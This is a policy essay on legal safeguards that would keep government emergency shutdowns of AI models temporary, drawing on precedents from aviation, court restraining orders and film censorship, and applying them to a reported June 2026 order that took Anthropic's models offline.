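To enforce a pause everywhere, an authority would need the power to inspect data centres and disable chips in countries that objected. It could use the same powers against political opponents or commercial rivals, and the people who ran it might become impossible to remove. PauseAI's design increases this danger because it gives one body both the licensing decisions and the cryptographic keys.

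Al Ramiah and colleagues cite nuclear controls as a model, but chips are harder than uranium to control without controlling their users. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without needing to know who uses the electricity. The same AI chip can train a dangerous model, design a drug or render a film, so a licensing body that wanted to stop only the dangerous training would need to know a great deal about what people were computing.

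Commenters on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, disagreed about his argument against pause regulation. One wrote that governments have largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government, and another that fairly light tracking of chips might be enough. A sceptic answered that if regulation stopped leading-edge research, people working at home would overtake it within months. Someone else asked why even centuries of stifling bureaucracy would be worse than the collapse of civilisation. One reply was that people may think such a collapse unlikely, or may see value in a world of AIs without humans. Much of the dispute depends on how likely a catastrophe is, since a person who expects one will accept a much greater risk of abuse.

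The risk of abuse also depends on the mechanism. PauseAI describes chips that would only prove roughly where they are, which would help an inspector without letting anyone shut the chips down. Licences could apply to every AI chip or only to very large clusters.

| Mechanism | What happens if the official does nothing | Continuing power over users |
|---|---|---|
| Order to a company | The model keeps running | Pressure from the threat of an order |
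| Location reports from chips | All chips keep running | Knowledge of where chips are, but no switch |
| Fixed limit on large training runs | Smaller runs continue | Little, unless someone can change the limit |
| Renewable licences for very large clusters | Those clusters stop | A regular decision about a few large operators |
| Renewable licences for every AI chip | All AI chips stop | A regular decision about everyone who uses them |

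The milder mechanisms are also weaker. Location reports cannot stop a training run, and a fixed limit blocks less each year as training becomes more efficient. A pause meant to last for years would probably need someone with the power to keep lowering the limit.

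## Safeguards that keep an emergency shutdown temporary

Unlike a renewable chip licence, an emergency order doesn't have to give anyone ongoing control, because a legislature can decide beforehand what justifies the order, when it ends and who can allow the model to be switched back on. Since June 2026, Anthropic and several policy writers have proposed ways to set these limits. Nobody has tested these proposals in a real AI shutdown, but judges, aviation regulators and presidents have worked under similar rules for decades.

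A safeguard reduces an official's bargaining power if it makes one of the five premises behind that power false, or at least less true:

| Premise | Safeguards that weaken it |
|---|---|
| A stop costs the developer a lot and the official little | Graduated measures, equal treatment of rival models, public reporting |
| The developer needs the same official's consent to restart | Automatic expiry, a different body for the restart decision, a test the developer can meet by itself |
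| No published test establishes when the official must consent | A published restart test |
| The official can order another stop later | A defined trigger, new evidence for every renewal |
| No reviewer acts in time | Written reasons, fast court review |

A ban on unrelated conditions leaves all five premises true and instead limits what the official may ask for.

### Triggers and reasons

A defined trigger prevents an official from ordering another stop just because a developer has broken a promise. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June order, called for the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes any of these worse.

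The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) issued with the essay contains several options for enforcement. Under the narrowest, an agency could not act on its own assessment of a model. It would have to show one of these failings:

- The developer has not published the required safety documents or obtained an independent evaluation.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
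- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- A risk assessment or independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

This would remove most of an official's discretion, but it would give much of the power to evaluators chosen by the developers. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The list may also be too slow for a flaw that an outsider finds after release. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days of Fable 5's launch, and officials would have had to wait for an evaluator to confirm that it mattered.

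OpenAI's rival proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The evaluator would therefore have no veto to use as a bargaining tool, but it also could not keep a dangerous model off the market. The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's proposal needs, including definitions of its thresholds, does not exist yet.

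Maldonado proposes a standard severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the public catalogue of software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to officials and developers. Before restricting an American hosted model, officials would also have to show that the ability in question is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. That requirement would have forced a decision on Anthropic's main argument in June. But the comparison should measure how easily each model does the task, not only whether it can, because a new model that finds a software flaw on its first attempt is more dangerous than an older one that needs fifty.

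Written reasons give a reviewer something to check. US judges already must give them at short notice when they issue a temporary restraining order, which freezes a situation before the other side has had a hearing. Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires such an order to state when the judge issued it, what the injury is, why it is irreparable, and why the other side got no notice. Lutnick's letter did not explain why these two models posed a special risk, and Maldonado writes that the government presented its evidence verbally.

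The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government orders a company to suspend a public model. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. Officials could still paste the same vague paragraph into every order, so the requirement works only if someone rejects inadequate findings. The requirement could also make developers more secretive if their own test results are used as evidence for a suspension. The article therefore recommends against making the threshold for a review depend on what companies volunteer.

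### Smaller steps first

A developer loses less if officials must try milder measures before a full shutdown. Maldonado would borrow the procedure that software companies use for security flaws. The government would tell the developer about a jailbreak privately and give it a fixed period to patch its safeguards and verify the repair. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed, and they could then restrict one ability or limit the strongest models to vetted users. Maldonado cites the June settlement, which restored Mythos 5 for roughly 100 institutions, as proof that narrower options existed.

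The procedure works only if the model can safely keep running during the repair. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm, and in June the two sides would have argued about that exception.

The length of the repair period matters too. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw, partly because customers have to install the patch themselves. The provider of a hosted model installs a patch once, on its own servers, so a simple repair might take days, although Anthropic's repair took more than two weeks.

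Milder measures need the same safeguards as a shutdown. If an official must convince a judge before switching a model off but can slow it down without giving reasons, the official will tend to slow it down. A six-month slowdown that cuts a developer's revenue by a tenth costs it as much as an 18-day shutdown.

### Orders that run out

An expiry date does little to keep a shutdown temporary if the official can easily renew the order. Two American laws show how much the date's effect depends on who grants the renewal.

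A temporary restraining order issued without notice lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for a similar period for good cause, and the restrained party can agree to a longer extension. Under the same rule, a single extension would have covered the whole Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted about 18 days, but officials would have had to persuade a judge on 26 June that the emergency was continuing. Allowing extensions by agreement is a weak point, because a developer that wants good relations with officials may accept an extension it could have fought.

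Emergency powers can last for decades when the person who declares an emergency can also renew it, as under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency under the Act ends after a year unless the president extends it, which requires no new evidence and nobody else's consent. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes ineffective without the president's signature. Congress then had to rely on resolutions that the president can veto, as Donald Trump did in 2019 to preserve an emergency on the Mexican border.

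The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring new evidence for each renewal of a shutdown order, which is stricter than the 1976 Act. This helps only if someone other than the official who issued the order judges the evidence. A second order based on the same facts should also count as a renewal. Otherwise, an official could let one order lapse and sign another the next morning to avoid this requirement.

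Some proposals set an expiry date for the permission to offer a model instead of for the shutdown order. In *Governing AI R&D*, an analysis of the legal risks of licensing AI models, Mark and Scher (2025) suggest that licences should lapse unless the developer renews them, so that no company acquires an indefinite right to offer a model. This makes sense for a regulator that wants to review old decisions, but, as with the chip licences, the model would be shut down if nobody acted.

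Automatic expiry could also return a dangerous model to service because a judge was slow or a government lawyer missed a deadline. A statute could reduce that risk by keeping the order in force for a few more days once officials apply for an extension, though every contested order would then last slightly longer.

### Restarting without the official's permission

Aviation has a working example of a restart test. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type. Eighteen days later it approved a detailed inspection procedure. Airlines could return each aircraft to service once their mechanics had inspected it and fixed any problems they found, without having to make promises about their future fleets.

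When the FAA approved the inspections, it also announced that it would not let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX until quality control improved. It held production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when it allowed 42. The restriction addressed a likely cause of the accident, and the FAA had authority over Boeing's production before the grounding. Even so, a grounding that began to ease after 18 days came with a production limit that lasted for most of two years.

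A test for AI models is harder to write than a list of bolts to check, and it goes out of date faster. Mark and Scher describe the usual process for issuing a major federal rule. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final text. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing. An agency that had started the process on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 could finish in February 2027, five months after Fable 5.1 went on sale.

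Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps. Agencies can already skip public comment when they have "good cause", and a 2012 survey by Congress's auditors found that about a third of federal rules appeared without advance notice. But an official who can quickly rewrite the test can also make it harder just as a developer is about to pass. A statute could prevent this by letting a stopped developer rely on the test in force on the day of the order, unless a court agrees that new evidence justifies a stricter one.

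Someone other than the developer has to check that the conditions for ending a shutdown have been met. The Atlantic Council article proposes that CAISI review models for safety and that BIS, the export-control bureau, be allowed to restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. This separates the technical judgement from the power to enforce it. However, both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, so in June both would have answered to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to the article, CAISI also lacks money and a confirmed director, and would have to grow.

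Aviation law separates the two roles more completely. When the FAA suspends an airline's or a pilot's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must decide within five days. Its independence has limits, though, since President Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025, and federal judges are much harder to remove.

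### Court review that arrives in time

The closest legal precedent concerns film censorship. In the early 1960s, Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a state board before showing it. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and a court convicted him, although the state conceded the board would have approved the film. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

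The judges objected to the board's procedure, not to the existence of a censor. The board had no deadline, a rejected exhibitor had to sue and prove the film lawful, and the film stayed off the screen in the meantime. In the one reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the exhibitor waited four months for the first court decision and six for the final one. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, but few exhibitors would fight that long over a single film. The judges also distrusted the board's judgement, "because the censor's business is to censor". A national security official may be similarly biased towards finding threats.

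The court set three conditions for a system of this kind:

1. The censor must prove that the film is unlawful.
2. Within a short, fixed period the censor must either approve the film or go to court. Any restraint before the court's decision can only preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as possible.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The judges cited as an example a New York procedure against obscene books, which provided for a hearing one day after the two sides set out their positions and a decision within two days after the hearing ended. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an ordinance that allowed officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court.

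For an AI model, the most useful of these conditions is the duty to go to court. Challenging the June order in court meant suing Lutnick, and the only lawsuit ended when he withdrew the order. Under a rule like the one in *Freedman*, he would have had to file a case himself within days or let the models return. Anthropic's framework includes the option of letting the agency restrict a model only by suing. The requirement to preserve the existing situation would also help a developer, at least once a model is on sale, because it would then mean letting people keep using the model.

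It is unsettled whether the Constitution requires any of this for AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but not the weights. A court might also decide that safety tests regulate what a model does, regardless of the ideas it expresses, in which case the *Freedman* conditions may not apply. Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point in a later version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. Congress can write the *Freedman* conditions into a shutdown law before these questions are settled.

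Fast review can still fail if judges defer to officials on national security. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain label during a military conflict. A judge who has five days to assess a hacking demonstration may also prefer to keep a model shut down, since nobody will blame the judge for lost revenue. Putting the burden of proof on the government helps, but it doesn't remove that temptation.

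Court review also limited Maryland's film censors but did not abolish them. The state revised its law after 1965 and kept censoring films until 1981, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*.

### Unrelated demands and unequal treatment

In American property law, a condition on a building permit must serve the same purpose as refusing the permit would. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), where a state agency would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they allowed the public to walk across their land. The agency said it was protecting the view of the sea from the road, but a path along the beach did not help protect that view.

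A similar rule for AI would have let Lutnick insist that Fable 5 be repaired, and probably that further jailbreaks be reported, but he would have struggled to justify a condition about future models. However, a developer can "voluntarily" promise to meet such a condition, which is how Anthropic described several of its own promises, and a court cannot easily tell whether an official demanded it. A stricter rule would make any promise given while a model is off unenforceable unless it addresses the fault. The developer would then gain little by offering more, because an official would know that the promise might not last.

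Even Anthropic's proposal suggests, as one remedy, banning a developer from releasing further covered models until it corrects a violation. Such a ban might be the only effective penalty for a company that keeps skipping its safety tests. But it could also block a safe new model because of missing paperwork on an old one, which would give officials considerable leverage in what should be a small dispute.

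Officials would have more to lose from ordering a shutdown if they had to apply the same standard to every model with equivalent abilities, because a dispute with one company could force them to shut down its competitors' products too. Anthropic proposes such a rule, and would also bar officials from favouring or punishing a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' risks. Rozenshtein noted that in June the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* described a suspicion that senior officials were picking favourites for personal and political reasons.

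The Constitution gives a developer a little protection against being singled out. Mark and Scher discuss an Illinois village that refused to connect a homeowner named Olech to the water supply unless she granted it a 33-foot strip across her property, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted that singling out one person without a rational reason can violate the right to equal protection. Mark and Scher think a developer is very unlikely to win on that ground, since the government can usually give some reason for treating two models differently. A statute could hold the government to a higher standard, but a developer whose model leads the field would still be hard to protect, because the official can stop that model alone if no other is equivalent.

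Public reporting also makes a shutdown politically riskier for the official, because voters, allies and rival developers can see what happened. A notice could give the date, the trigger, the expiry date and every condition officials asked for, and leave the technical evidence in a classified annex. The list of conditions would be especially useful, since outsiders still cannot tell which of Anthropic's promises officials had demanded. But officials may classify too much, and publicity will not restrain an official whose supporters approve of the shutdown.

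### The June case under a model rule

Suppose that before June 2026 Congress had passed a law limiting a shutdown order to five days unless an independent panel extended it. Officials would have to show the panel written evidence. A model could restart if it gave attackers no significant help beyond what other available models give, or if its safeguards blocked the reported technique at least 99% of the time. Officials could not use export controls or any other law to get around these limits.

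| Date | What happened | Under the model rule |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | An official phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes | The same call is possible |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives, and both models are offline that night | A written order describes the danger and the evidence; Fable 5 probably still goes offline |
| 15 and 16 June | Talks in Washington reach an impasse | Both sides give their evidence to the panel |
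| Wednesday 17 June, 5:21 p.m. | The models stay off | The order ends unless the panel extends it |
| 26 June | Lutnick restores Mythos 5 to organisations on a list | Mythos 5 stays off only if the panel has found separate grounds |
| 30 June and 1 July | Lutnick lifts the controls after Anthropic makes its promises, and Fable 5 returns | If Fable 5 needed a repair, it returns when it passes the test |

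The panel's decision on 17 June would have depended on evidence that is still partly secret. If the panel had accepted Anthropic's argument that other public models could do the same things, Fable 5 would have returned after five days without a repair. If the NSA had shown that a skilled attacker could get much further, the panel would have extended the order, and Anthropic would have needed its new classifier to bring the model back.

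In that case Fable 5 might have stayed offline about as long as it did. The work could have gone somewhat faster, because Anthropic's engineers would have known the target on the first day instead of submitting changes that officials found inadequate. But such a rule does not guarantee a short shutdown, because a dangerous model should stay off until someone has fixed it.

Mythos 5 might have stayed online, because the reported jailbreak concerned the filters on Fable 5. Officials would have needed other grounds to stop a model that only vetted organisations could use. They might have cited the South Korean company's earlier access, though Anthropic had already ended it.

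The five-day limit, which the real order lacked, would have changed the official's bargaining position most. Suppose again that Anthropic lost $20 million a day. An offer to lift the order early would have been worth up to $100 million to the company on the first night and $20 million with one day left. After that, the panel would have controlled the date, and Lutnick could have offered only to stop opposing a restart. Because the official would still have had a good deal of leverage at the start, the limit also needs the ban on unrelated conditions.

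According to a Miami Herald timeline, the White House and Anthropic reportedly began drafting a joint framework for AI risks on 18 June. Under the model rule, the order would have expired the evening before unless the panel extended it. Without an extension, Anthropic would have been negotiating with its models back in service, though the two sides might still have drafted a framework. Lutnick also could not have reserved an open-ended right to reimpose the restrictions, and would have needed a new trigger and new evidence to do so.

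Even with a law about shutdown orders, several things would have stayed the same. An order about foreigners would still have cut off everyone on Friday night, and foreign politicians would have drawn the same conclusion about depending on American models. Officials had been approving lists of Mythos users since the spring without any shutdown order, so the law would not have ended that. Anthropic would still have been fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares, and it might have offered early access to future models anyway.

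### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

An official who discovers an attack in progress may not have time for procedure. If a model is helping someone break into a power grid, a hearing next week is too late. The evidence may also come from a spy or an intercepted message, and revealing it could endanger the source or teach other attackers the technique.

The first problem can be solved by letting the order take effect immediately and reviewing it soon afterwards. American law has long allowed this for physical dangers. In a 1908 case that Mark and Scher cite, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize diseased food from a cold store before the owner had a hearing. By contrast, in 1971 the court required Georgia to consider whether an uninsured driver might be at fault for an accident before suspending the driver's licence. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the government to stop a truly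 dangerous model before its developer has a full hearing. For an imminent catastrophe, Anthropic would allow provisional measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them.

Emergencies that leave no time to go to a judge may also be rarer than officials suggest. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable harm. On 12 June, more than four hours passed between the government's first call and Lutnick's letter, which may have been enough time to request such an order.

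In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that police with a judge's warrant could seize a film as evidence, as long as a prompt hearing was available. If the exhibitor had no other copy, the trial court was to allow the film to be copied so that showings could continue until the hearing. A shutdown law could similarly let hospitals or defenders of important networks keep using a model during the review, unless their use is part of the danger.

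Surveillance law has a tested procedure for reviewing emergency orders based on secret evidence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General approve emergency surveillance without a judge if the government applies to a special court within seven days. That court meets in secret and usually hears only the government, which is a serious weakness. Review of a shutdown could be less one-sided because the developer would already know about the order. The government could show its evidence to the developer's security-cleared lawyers, and the public could read a summary.

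An official who can act first can still impose one short shutdown for a bad reason. A firm time limit and a strict trigger reduce what a developer would concede to avoid a shutdown, and compensation for wrongful orders would reduce those concessions further. A private party that seeks a temporary restraining order normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government is exempt. Congress could remove that exemption for shutdowns of AI models. Officials might then hesitate in a real emergency, so compensation should probably depend on whether the evidence for the shutdown was reasonable at the time.

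### What no statute can supply

None of these safeguards applies when an official only makes a request, as the White House did over access to Mythos in April and the launch of GPT-5.6 in June. Neither request involved an order that could expire or a decision that could be appealed.

Courts can sometimes treat a request as a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices that called certain books objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that its notices amounted to censorship. A developer could make the same argument about an official's phone call, but it would have to prove what the official said and be willing to sue an agency it deals with every week.

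A law can require officials to record such calls and who warned them about a model, but it can't make them listen equally to everyone. Axios observed that Amazon's concerns reached Bessent through improvised channels, and that without a standard process, the future of AI may depend on who gets the government's attention first. A small security company with better evidence might have waited weeks for a reply.

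Reviewers also need to understand what they are reviewing. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that the country needs a technically capable agency that deals with companies in depth. She would have it assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because assessors will be under pressure to finish quickly if checks are tied to a launch date. Regular assessments would give a panel a record to consult when it has only five days to decide. Congress can create such an agency, but staffing it well takes years and money.

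Finally, the developer has to use its rights. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's label, but it is not known to have challenged the June order in court.
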